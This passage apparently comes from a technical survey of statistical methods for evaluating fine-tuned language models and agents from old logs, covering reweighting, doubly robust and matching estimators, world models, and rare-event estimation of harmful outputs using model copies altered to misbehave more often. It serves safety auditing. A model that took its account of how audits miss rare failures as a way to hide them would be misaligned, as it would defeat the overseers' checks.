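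A better scorer gives the doubly robust estimator only limited protection against weight collapse. Cutting every scoring error tenfold cuts the variance of the correction a hundredfold. But for a Gaussian tilt, where the mean squared weight is exp(2 KL), another 2.3 nats of KL divergence cancel that gain, which takes only 230 more tokens at 0.01 nats per token. In the Chatbot Arena benchmark, Landesberg and Narayan found that doubly robust estimates did no better than direct ones.

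All these corrections also assume that the old labels are fair measurements, which may not be true if users chose which model to use. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate it generously. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that rerunning the models and collecting labels in a small randomized experiment are together enough to recover each model's true average. The usage logs can then reduce the estimate's error, but they can't replace the experiment. The proof covers single responses, not conversations, in which the user's later messages also affect the output.

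### When the correction disappears

Xiang and colleagues prove that a collapse can shrink the doubly robust correction to almost zero. If the scorer is never wrong by more than C, the correction can't exceed C times the average weight. That average has an expected value of one, but after a collapse it is close to zero in nearly every sample. The estimate is then almost the same as the direct method's and keeps almost all of its bias. A developer could easily miss this, because a good scorer also produces a small correction.

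In the few remaining samples, the average weight is too large. Its expected value is 1, so if it is below 0.1 in 95% of samples, it has to average at least 18 in the other 5%.

Xiang and colleagues checked this in a simulation with exact weights, a thousand labels and a deliberately poor scorer. Each response was a list of five numbers, and the tuned model's numbers were shifted by varying amounts. Apart from a small effect of truncation, the first four shifts correspond to KL divergences of 2, 8, 18 and 32 nats. At 32 nats, the true value was about 9.9 and the doubly robust estimate was close to zero. The error varied by only 0.02 between repetitions, so repeating the analysis on new data would have made the estimate look reliable. PPI was off by 7.9, which is still a large error but smaller than the doubly robust one, because PPI's correction doesn't depend on the weights.

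When the probabilities are exact, the collapse is visible in the average weight. Self-normalizing the weights keeps the correction from vanishing, but the correction then depends on the few responses with the largest weights.

### Matching responses by meaning

OTROPE, the method that Xiang and colleagues propose, needs no token probabilities. It uses an embedding, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The estimator is

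V̂ = (1/N) Σ g(x̃ⱼ, ỹⱼ) + Σ vᵢ(fᵢ − gᵢ)

where the weights vᵢ are nonnegative and add up to one. Optimal transport sets them. Among all such weights, it finds the ones that bring the labeled responses closest to the tuned model's responses, measured by the average distance that probability has to move to turn one set into the other.

Nothing else restricts the weights, so in the exact solution each tuned-model response gives its share, 1/N, to the nearest labeled response. In effect, OTROPE corrects the grade of each tuned-model response by the scorer's error on the most similar labeled one. Xiang and colleagues use a smoothed version that spreads each share over several neighbors.

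This works under two main assumptions:

- **Overlap.** Wherever the tuned model's responses fall in the embedding space, the base model must also produce responses nearby. That is much weaker than requiring it to produce the same strings with reasonable probability.
- **Smoothness.** The scorer's error must depend only on the embedding and change gradually with it. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance, the correction is wrong by at most L times the average distance moved.

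Smoothness is the harder assumption to believe for safety failures. A working program and a subtly broken one can have almost the same embedding, and so can a sentence and its negation. If tuning introduces a failure that the archive doesn't contain, OTROPE matches it to the most similar ordinary response and applies that response's scoring error.

The guaranteed rate of convergence is also very slow. With n labels, the part of the error that depends on the labels shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/d₀), where d₀ is the effective dimension of the embedded responses. Xiang and colleagues estimate d₀ at 24 to 29 on real data. At 24, halving this bound takes about 17 million times as many labels. The actual error may fall much faster, but the theorem does not imply that it will.

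In the simulation, OTROPE had the smallest error at every shift, from 0.24 at 2 nats to 4.6 at 32 nats. But its embedding had only two dimensions, and one of them was the exact combination of the five numbers that determined the outcome, which a developer with real text wouldn't know.

### Errors on RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena

Xiang and colleagues also estimated how often people preferred a target model's responses to those of a pool of opponents. On RewardBench 2, the labeled responses came from Llama and Qwen models, and the targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a mixture of Claude and human responses. On Chatbot Arena, the labeled responses came from Koala-13B, and the targets were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. None of the targets is a fine-tuned version of a model that supplied the labeled responses.

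The scorer combined five small language models. The table gives average absolute errors in the win rate when a small neural network learned to combine the models.

| Method | Claude and human | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True win rate | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.755 | 0.607 |
| Importance sampling | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
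| PPI | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| PPI++ | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.301 | 0.196 |
| OTROPE | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as sole judge | 0.164 | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.228 |

The importance sampling and doubly robust rows use estimated weights rather than exact ones. Token probabilities were unavailable, so Xiang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two models' responses apart and converted its output into a ratio. If the classifier gives a probability p that a response came from the target, the estimated weight is (n/N) · p/(1 − p). The classifier's errors add to any collapse the true weights would have shown.

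OTROPE has the lowest error in every column, but its advantage on RewardBench 2 is uncertain. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its error was 0.103 and the doubly robust estimator's was 0.125, but OTROPE's error had a standard deviation of 0.077 over ten repetitions. The overlap assumption also looks doubtful on RewardBench 2. For 94% of target samples, compared with none on Chatbot Arena, the nearest labeled sample was more than twice as far away as the nearest other target sample.

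The Chatbot Arena results are clearer, but the variation across the ten repetitions understates their uncertainty. Each repetition used a sample of 1,600 of the 1,615 available Koala comparisons and the same full set of target responses, so the data were nearly identical each time.

Most of the improvement comes from having any correction at all. For the Claude and human mixture, the direct method had an error of 0.256. PPI's unweighted correction lowered it to 0.105, and matching lowered it to 0.071. The network that combines the judges also uses the embedding, so the embedding affects more than the matching. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the embedding with simple word counts, PPI's error for GPT-4 fell from 0.086 to 0.028 and OTROPE's from 0.049 to 0.013.

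In PPI++, reducing variance can bias the estimate when the two models differ. It starts from the base model's average label and adds λ times the difference between the scorer's averages for the two models. The formula for λ minimizes variance assuming both sets of responses come from the same distribution. With 1,600 labels and 998 GPT-4 responses, λ would be only about 0.38 even with a perfect scorer, so the estimate would move only about 38% of the way from Koala's win rate to GPT-4's.

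### Weighting by state

Reinforcement learning has another remedy for collapsed weights, which applies when an agent can reach the same state in many ways. Marginalized importance sampling ignores the path and weights each reward by how much more often the new policy visits that state and takes that action:

weight = d_π(s, a) / d₀(s, a)

Here d_π and d₀ are the frequencies of the state and action under the two policies. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that these weights never have higher variance than products over the whole path. For a robot, a state might be the position of its arm, and the weight doesn't depend on which movements led there.

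*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives the simplest estimator for a finite set of states. The estimator groups the logged paths that reach the same state at the same time and averages their products of action ratios. The gain comes from averaging over many paths, which evens out the extreme products.

The state of a language model is the whole prefix, meaning the prompt and every token so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to a given prefix, so there is nothing to average. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, proves that the state ratio then equals the product of the earlier token ratios in every sample, not just on average. Multiplying by the current token's ratio gives the ordinary weight. The same holds for an agent whose context records every tool output, because the probabilities of those outputs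 cancel. Siboni confirmed this on a model small enough to calculate exactly, with four possible tokens and responses of six tokens. The full correction had no bias, but when the models differed most, its ESS fraction was only about a quarter.

A developer could reduce the variance by treating different prefixes as one state, for example by keeping only the last few tokens. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) gives an example in which two equivalent states have ratios of about 0 and 100, and merging them gives a ratio of 1. But the states have to be equivalent in their rewards and in what can follow. Two prefixes that end in the same ten words usually aren't, because a language model's next token and a person's final judgment can both depend on what came earlier. Keeping more history reduces this problem but increases the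 variance again. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) proves that the error of the state-based estimator grows with the length of history in the ratio, under conditions that include a linear model of the ratio.

Where states recur, an auditor can also choose new trials to fill gaps in the logs. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) chooses trials that minimize one plus the chi-square divergence between the target policy's visits and those in the logs and new trials combined. This quantity is the inverse of the ESS fraction over states and actions. Choosing trials this way improved estimates in a grid world, a simulated lunar lander and a driving task based on real logs. All three had a limited set of actions and a state much smaller than a full transcript.

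### Weighting coarser choices

Reweighting can still work if the new policy changes only a small choice and leaves the text that follows from it alone. Suppose a system first picks an option k, such as whether to search the web, and an unchanged model then writes the response. The text probabilities cancel, leaving

w = π(k | x) / π0(k | x)

If the old policy picked each of eight options at least 5% of the time, no weight can exceed 20. The ESS fraction is then at least 5%, whatever the length of the text.

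The health-coaching study by Ozolcer and Bae, for example, weighted only the choice of tool and style. Its clipping rate was at most 0.29%, or about one of the 350 logged turns. That is a large improvement on whole-response weights, although a low clipping rate doesn't guarantee a high ESS.

The study gives stronger evidence that coarse weights are usable than that its estimates are right. Always using a tool scored 0.304 on the combined measure and never using one scored 0.044, but their 95% intervals overlap. Always using a tool also appeared to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence, but the study had only seven users in four groups, so at least one group had no more than one user. The estimates also treat the conversation before each turn as fixed, so they don't measure how a new policy would change whole conversations.

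Fine-tuning usually changes the text itself, so coarse weights need an extra assumption. A developer could sort responses into refusals and answers and reweight the two groups to match the tuned model's refusal rate. If 2% of the base model's answers are harmful and the tuned model answers 70% of the time, the estimated share of harmful responses is 1.4%. This is right only if the tuned model's answers are harmful as often as the base model's, which is often what the developer wants to find out.

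The weights can also collapse over many coarse choices in a row. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a system that picks one of 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses every four hours. The system's probabilities were known exactly, but the clinicians' had to be estimated. Over whole hospital stays, the ESS was 1.9 out of 500 patients, even with each step's ratio limited to between 1/20 and 20, which affected 47% of steps. A simpler model trained only to imitate the clinicians had an ESS of 2.46.

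Pei and colleagues report a doubly robust gain of 0.214 over the clinicians, on a scale where death is −1 and survival is 1. Since the weights are self-normalized, the correction depends on about two patients. A second estimate, from a learned model of long-term outcomes, agreed with the first, but the two aren't independent because the doubly robust estimate uses the same model's predictions. At another hospital, they blended the policy with the estimated clinician policy until the ESS was at least 10% of patients in validation data. The weights became more even because the blended policy was closer to what clinicians already do, and the estimated gain was no longer distinguishable from zero.

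### Simulating the environment for agents

The scorer-based methods assume that the developer can run the tuned model. For an agent that buys things or changes files, running it may be slow, costly or harmful, and replaying old logs is a poor substitute. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) stopped coding agents partway through a task, rebuilt the environment, and let a different model continue. After an early switch, about three quarters of the runs differed at the next action, compared with 35% and 6% when the original model continued. At least 92% of the later states in the old log never occurred in the new run. Predictions from the logs were wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real run was a success. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those cases, though five is a small sample.

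A world model is a learned simulator that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, train one on logged runs and then evaluate a new agent inside it:

1. An encoder turns each observation, such as a web page, into a short list of numbers.
2. An adapter converts these numbers into input that the new agent can read, and the agent chooses an action.
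3. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, produces the next observation from the history and the action.
4. Another network predicts the reward, and the cycle repeats until the simulated task ends.

The estimate is the average total reward over many simulated runs. It uses no importance weights, which matters because the log weights in these tests reached magnitudes of 18 to 35 nats. The method assumes that the logged data cover the situations the new agent will encounter, and that small prediction errors don't build up over many steps. Liu and colleagues give no bound on the total error.

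Liu and colleagues also steer each simulated observation toward futures in which the new agent would find the logged actions likely. This step is hard to justify in theory, because a real environment responds to the history and the action, whichever agent took it. Their formula also omits the old agent's probabilities from the denominator, so even with a perfect model of the logs, it recovers the new agent's true distribution only if the old agent gave every logged run's actions the same total probability. They state that a perfect model is enough. Steering did improve the rankings in their tests. On a shopping task, removing it lowered the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.30 in a single run.

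Across six setups, the average rank correlation between estimated and real performance was 0.82. Each setup had only five or ten points, and the 95% interval for one setup ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Most of the points were the same agent with different shares of random actions mixed in, so a developer who assumed that random actions hurt performance might have ranked many of them correctly. The results therefore support rough ranking but provide little evidence about absolute success rates. The method also needs the new agent's gradients and input embeddings, so it can't be used on models available only through an API.

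### Comparison of methods

Checking for most of the warning signs below requires some new data from the tuned model, which can be new responses, a few new labels or a few real runs.

| Method | Required access | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPI | New responses, a scorer, old labels | The scorer's average error is the same for both models | A few new labels show a different average error |
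| Doubly robust | The same, plus exact probabilities from both models | The weights are usable or the scorer is accurate | The average weight is far from one, or a few responses dominate the correction |
| OTROPE | New responses, a scorer, old labels, an embedding | Similar responses get similar scoring errors | New responses are far from any labeled one |
| State weighting | Logs with recurring states | Merged histories have the same future | Most states appear only once |
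| Coarse choices | Logged choices and their probabilities | Outcomes for a given choice don't change | New labels differ within a choice, or the ESS falls over many steps |
| World model | Logged runs, the agent's gradients and embeddings | The simulator is accurate where the new agent goes | Simulated and real results differ for agents that have already run |

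## Auditing a tuned model with data from its base model

An auditor who can run the tuned model should usually sample from it. New responses are cheap, and they need no weights. Reweighting an archive of base-model responses makes sense mainly in three situations:

- Labels cost far more than responses. If physicians graded the archive, for example, a second round of grading may be unaffordable.
- The auditor can score text with the tuned model but can't run it at scale, as with an agent that is slow or risky to run.
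- Only logs survive. Nobody can rerun what real users did after reading an answer. If the tuned model itself is gone, someone must also have saved its probabilities for the archived responses.

Using the archive without weights is safe only if the two models are almost identical. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, bounds the difference between a model's average loss on a fixed set of responses and its average loss on responses it generates. For losses between 0 and L, the difference is at most 2L times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a failure rate, the factor of 2 is unnecessary, so the difference is at most the distance. In the three-response example, the distance is 0.60 and the failure rate rose by 39 percentage points.

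A measured KL divergence also limits the total variation distance between the two models, which is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. If the divergence is 0.02 nats, fine-tuning can't have changed the rate of any behavior by more than 10 percentage points. That limit might be good enough for a common behavior, but it's too loose for a failure that should occur less than once in a thousand responses.

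Reweighting also requires more access than direct sampling, which only involves sending prompts and reading the responses. The auditor needs the archive's token IDs, the base model's probabilities at generation time, and the tuned model's probability for every token of text that the auditor supplies. Landesberg and Narayan found that the largest providers didn't offer these tuned-model probabilities for their chat models. An outside auditor therefore needs the model's weights or the developer's help, and with either one can normally draw new responses too. The most common reason to reweight is therefore to avoid the cost of labeling new responses.

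### How many responses a rate requires

Suppose a behavior has rate b in the base model and rate a in the tuned model, and let f be 1 for responses that show it and 0 for the rest. The estimate that divides by n has variance

(1/n) · (E₀[w²f] − a²)

Write χ²_B for the chi-square divergence between the two models' responses given that both show the behavior. It measures how unevenly tuning changed the different forms of the behavior. By the same identity as in the coverage bound,

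E₀[w²f] = (a²/b) · (1 + χ²_B)

Dividing the variance by a² gives the squared relative error, and setting that equal to ε² gives

n ≈ (1 + χ²_B) / (b · ε²)

The audit needs at least about 1/(b · ε²) base-model samples, and that many is enough only if tuning changed the probability of every form of the behavior by the same factor. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance in the same way for any sampling model, with one term for how rarely the model shows the behavior and another for how much the weights vary among the samples that show it.

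Estimating a behavior's rate by sampling the tuned model directly takes about 1/(a · ε²) responses, where a is that rate and ε is the relative error. If tuning raised the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1%, a relative error of 0.3 takes about 1,100 responses from the tuned model, or at least 1.1 million from the base model. Either sample contains about 11 examples of the behavior, because 1/0.3² is about 11.

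The formula for base-model responses doesn't include the tuned rate a, so the archive is only as informative as the examples of the behavior it contains, however common that behavior has become after tuning. An archive of 5,000 responses has a 95% chance of containing no examples of this behavior.

The table gives the numbers for a relative error of 0.3. The base-model column assumes even weights, so it shows the best case.

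| Effect of tuning | Base rate | Tuned rate | Base-model responses | Tuned-model responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introduced | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1.1 million | 1,100 |
| Amplified | 1% | 10% | 1,100 | 100 |
| Unchanged | 1% | 1% | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Suppressed | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 11,100 |
| Almost eliminated | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1.1 million |

Base-model data are thus weakest for behaviors that tuning introduced or amplified, which are often the ones an auditor most wants to find.

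Responses without the behavior add nothing to the estimate that divides by n, so their weights don't affect its variance. The relevant ESS covers only the examples:

ESS_B = (Σ wᵢfᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²fᵢ

The relative error is roughly 1/√ESS_B, so a relative error of 0.3 requires an ESS_B of about 11. Self-normalization would make the estimate depend on the other weights again, so it is a poor choice for a rare behavior when the weights are exact.

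### Behaviors that tuning suppressed

Suppressed behaviors are easier because their weights are usually small. Suppose no response that shows the behavior has a weight above c. Then w²f is never more than c · wf, so

E₀[w²f] ≤ c · E₀[wf] = c · a

and c/(a · ε²) base-model responses are enough. If c is 1, meaning that tuning made no form of the behavior more common, the archive is at least as good per response as direct sampling. If c is 1/50, it is at least 50 times better. An amplified behavior can't have such a cap, because its weights average a/b, which is above 1.

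*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* notes that freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs frequently, and that later training pushes these outputs into the tails of the distribution. An auditor who wants to know how much of an old problem remains in the tuned model may therefore have many archived examples of it from the base model.

For instance, suppose tuning reduced a failure from 5% of responses to 0.1% and reduced all its forms by the same factor. About 210 base-model responses are then as informative as 11,100 new ones from the tuned model. But suppose 4.9 of the 5 percentage points came from a blunt form that tuning removed completely, and the other 0.1 from a roundabout form that it left unchanged. The blunt examples then get a weight of 0 and the roundabout ones a weight of 1, so only the roundabout ones count, and reweighting takes 11,100 responses, as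 many as sampling from the tuned model.

General changes in style can also remove the advantage, because they affect failures as much as any other text. The archive is better than direct sampling only while 1 + χ²_B is below b/a. With Gaussian log weights, the KL divergence among the failures must therefore be below half of log(b/a). For a 50-fold reduction, the limit is 1.96 nats, or 0.0024 nats per token over 800 tokens. The advantage is thus most plausible for short responses, or for labels that depend only on the first few sentences.

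### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

An auditor who can choose the sampling model can alter a copy of the tuned model to show the behavior more often, sample from the copy instead of the base model, and weight the responses back to the tuned model. If the copy shows the behavior at rate r, the budget rule becomes (1 + χ²_B)/(r · ε²), where χ²_B now compares the tuned model with the copy. In theory, the best copy is the tuned model conditioned on the behavior, which would give the exact rate from a single response, but computing its probabilities requires already knowing that rate.

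Wu and Hilton (2024) describe an early application of importance sampling to language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used small models that always choose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. With 65,536 model calls, importance sampling gave useful estimates of rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they checked against 4.3 billion random inputs. But the method has to find inputs that cause the output, and it fails when it can't find them.

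Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the idea to harmful responses to a fixed prompt. They first asked five safety-trained open models 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose its most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% over 10,000 random samples per question. Its rate of harmful answers was therefore low but not zero for many of the questions.

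They then built altered copies that gave harmful answers more often. Two adjustments kept the copies close to the original model, and both limit the weights. One mixes the original's next-token probabilities into the copy's, giving the original a share α. Each token ratio is then at most 1/α, but the bound for a whole response of T tokens is 1/α^T, which is enormous for long responses. Randomly picking one of the two models to write each whole response would keep every weight at or below 1/α. In the other adjustment, the original model writes everything after the first few tokens. Every later token ratio is then exactly 1, so the weight can't collapse as the response gets longer.

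The estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Angell and colleagues report estimating rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but their check is rough at that rate. Each reference estimate came from 10,000 ordinary samples, which would contain one harmful response on average and none 37% of the time. They also dropped questions whose reference estimate was zero, so the remaining reference estimates at that rate are about 58% too high on average. The comparison supports the estimates only to the right order of magnitude at 1 in 10,000, and more precisely at higher rates.

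A later test is better evidence that the method finds real risks. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each question and estimated the rate of harmful answers for each paraphrase. They also drew 100 ordinary samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B on a subset of 100 questions. At least one sample was harmful for 11% of the original questions, compared with 61% of the paraphrases with the highest estimates. Rephrasing often changed the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an audit that uses a single wording can miss most of the risk.

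They also used the estimates to forecast the worst case among new questions. If a fraction F of questions have a rate below some threshold, the chance that at least one of m new questions has a rate at or above it is 1 − F^m. The forecasts were accurate on held-out data, but this was an easy test because the random split put paraphrases of the same question on both sides.

The method needs access to the model's internals and an automatic judge that detects the harm. The experiments covered single-turn questions and models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues didn't sample from an earlier version of the model, so the advantage for suppressed behaviors follows from the formulas but hasn't been tested directly.

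### Forms of the behavior that the copy misses

A copy that often misbehaves can still give a bad estimate. Suppose the tuned model fails in two equally likely ways, with a total rate of 1 in 10,000. The copy fails in the first way half the time and in the second way once in 100,000 responses. A sample of 1,000 responses from the copy usually contains about 500 failures, all of the first kind. They have equal weights, so ESS_B is at its maximum, but the estimate is only half the true rate because the sample contains no failures of the second kind. About 1% of the time, the sample contains one failure of the second kind, with a weight of 5, and the estimate is about 50 times too high. The average weight doesn't reveal the usual error, because it is only 0.00005 below its expected value of 1.

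Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage and try to prevent it while training the copy. Their objective rewards the copy for moving toward the behavior and penalizes the KL divergence from the copy to the original model, summed over the tokens of each sampled response. The chi-square divergence determines the variance, but they don't penalize it directly because its largest contributions come from responses that the copy rarely writes, so a training batch usually misses them.

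The penalty gets stronger when a batch's ESS is below a target and weaker when the ESS is above it. Once at least 10% of responses show the behavior, Yang and colleagues switch to the ESS among those responses. They warn that a high observed ESS doesn't guarantee coverage of forms of the behavior that the copy hasn't produced.

The tests covered 319 events, mostly the appearance of a particular word in up to 50 generated tokens. Next-token probabilities give very accurate reference rates for such events, but not for a judge's verdict on harm. For events with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Including the compute for training the copy, the method used about 950 times less compute than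 direct sampling.

Training isn't worthwhile for more common events. When the event was producing three given words in order within ten tokens, the method used more computing than direct sampling at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and slightly less at 3 in 100,000. The gains were smaller if the words could come in any order, because the copy then had to cover more ways of producing them. Harmful behavior can take many more forms, so a safety audit would probably gain less than 950-fold.

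One of their results shows a problem with scoring such methods by relative mean squared error. This measure improved most for an event with a rate of about one in 10 billion, even though the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low. An underestimate can't have a squared relative error above 1, while an estimate ten times too high has one of 81. The measure therefore favors methods that miss the behavior, which is the more dangerous error in an audit. Yang and colleagues instead report how many orders of magnitude separate an estimate from the truth, and count an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

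### Similar ESS, very different errors

Auditors can also reach rare behavior without altering a copy of the model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses a Markov chain that repeatedly cuts a response at a random point, regenerates the rest, and accepts or rejects the result according to a score. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, this approach worked for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

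*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and reallocates the samples during generation. At regular points, the method sorts the unfinished responses into groups by how likely each seems to end in the behavior. It copies responses in thinly populated groups and drops some from crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups, but its variance depends heavily on that choice.

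They compared several versions with two other methods: the altered-copy approach of Angell and colleagues, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns which unfinished responses to keep. The tests used a small story-writing model, and the event was a toxic continuation of a given opening. Each run used 14,336 samples. The last column below is the variance of direct sampling divided by the method's variance. The values for the two other methods are derived from the published spread between runs.

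| Method | ESS | Error of the average estimate | Runs that gave zero | Gain over direct sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 732 | 10.5% | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| Altered copy | 747 | 34.7% | 10.9% | 0.6 |
| Groups by toxicity score | 751 | 49.7% | 5.9% | 0.4 |
| Groups by internal state, version 1 | 751 | 1.0% | 5.9% | 2.0 |
| Groups by internal state, version 2 | 752 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 2.2 |
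| Groups by internal state, version 3 | 764 | 4.3% | 8.8% | 1.0 |
| Random groups | 4,085 | 72.8% | 91.2% | 0.2 |

Six methods have an ESS close to 750, but their errors range from 1% to 50%. Random grouping has by far the highest ESS, at 4,085, but the worst result. It estimated zero in 91% of runs. Only about 0.1% of its samples were toxic, or 14 responses at most, so its ESS must come almost entirely from harmless ones.

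The errors are too noisy to rank the better methods. The reference rate, 1.24 in 100,000, comes from about 13 toxic responses in a million, so it has a standard error of roughly 28%. The average estimates are about as uncertain. An error of 1% is therefore partly luck, and the differences in variance are more informative. They show at most a twofold gain. Even with the best method, a single run still has a standard error larger than the rate.

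Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, and their method again had smaller errors than the altered copy. That comparison is less convincing. Angell and colleagues designed the altered copy to give harmful answers more often than the original model, but in two of the three published categories it gave them less often (2.3% instead of 2.6%, and 1.9% instead of 3.8%). At a true rate of 2.6%, direct sampling with the same 1,024 responses would have had a standard error of 19% of the rate, about the same as the new method's.

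Their most useful result for auditors is about what happens when the definition of harm changes. They reused old samples after lowering the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000. The altered copy's error rose from 3% to 58% because it was built around the original definition, while the new method's errors stayed at or below 14%. An archive of ordinary base-model responses has the same advantage, since nobody designed it around one behavior, so an auditor only has to relabel the responses instead of replacing them.

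### A procedure for choosing

These steps require an archive of n labeled base-model responses and enough access to score text with both models. The examples use n = 5,000.

1. Count the archived examples of the behavior. With k examples, the relative error is at best about 1/√k, and this check needs no probabilities. If there are fewer than about ten, the archive can't give a useful rate. Skip this step when estimating an average quality score.

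2. Draw about 200 responses from the tuned model on the archive's prompts, compute their log weights, and average them to get the KL divergence. At 8 nats with Gaussian log weights, the standard error is about 0.3 nats. A more precise method replaces each token's log ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, found that this kind of averaging reduced the variance for every pair of models they tested. They also give a counterexample to the claim by Amini and colleagues that it can never increase the variance.

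3. Compare the KL divergence with log n, which is 8.5 nats for 5,000 responses. Above that level, don't reweight. For an ESS of 100, the divergence has to be below log(n/100), or 3.9 nats, even in the best case, and below half of that, or about 2 nats, if the log weights are Gaussian.

4. Check coverage and tails with the same 200 responses. Look for weights above n. The archive should contain less than one response of that kind on average, so their share of the tuned model's output is effectively missing from it. If none of the 200 has such a weight, the missing share is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. Read the responses with the largest weights, because they show what tuning added.

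5. If the archive passes these checks, compute its weights. Their average should be close to 1, and no single response should dominate. For a failure rate, use ESS_B, the ESS among the failures.

Step 4 is necessary even when the KL divergence is tiny. Raising the probability of a behavior from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, while scaling down the probabilities of all other outputs proportionally, gives a KL divergence of only 0.06 nats.

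| Result | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| Low KL, no very large weights, enough examples | Reweight the archive |
| High KL or poor coverage, but a usable automatic scorer | Reuse the prompts and the scorer on new responses, and correct the scorer with a few new labels |
| New kinds of response that the scorer may misjudge | Sample from the tuned model and label the responses |
| A known behavior too rare for direct sampling | Sample from an altered copy and weight back |

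An auditor who hadn't thought to look for that behavior would have nothing to count in step 1. But the 200 new responses in step 2 would have an 87% chance of including at least one example, and the auditor would probably read it in step 4 because of its large weight.
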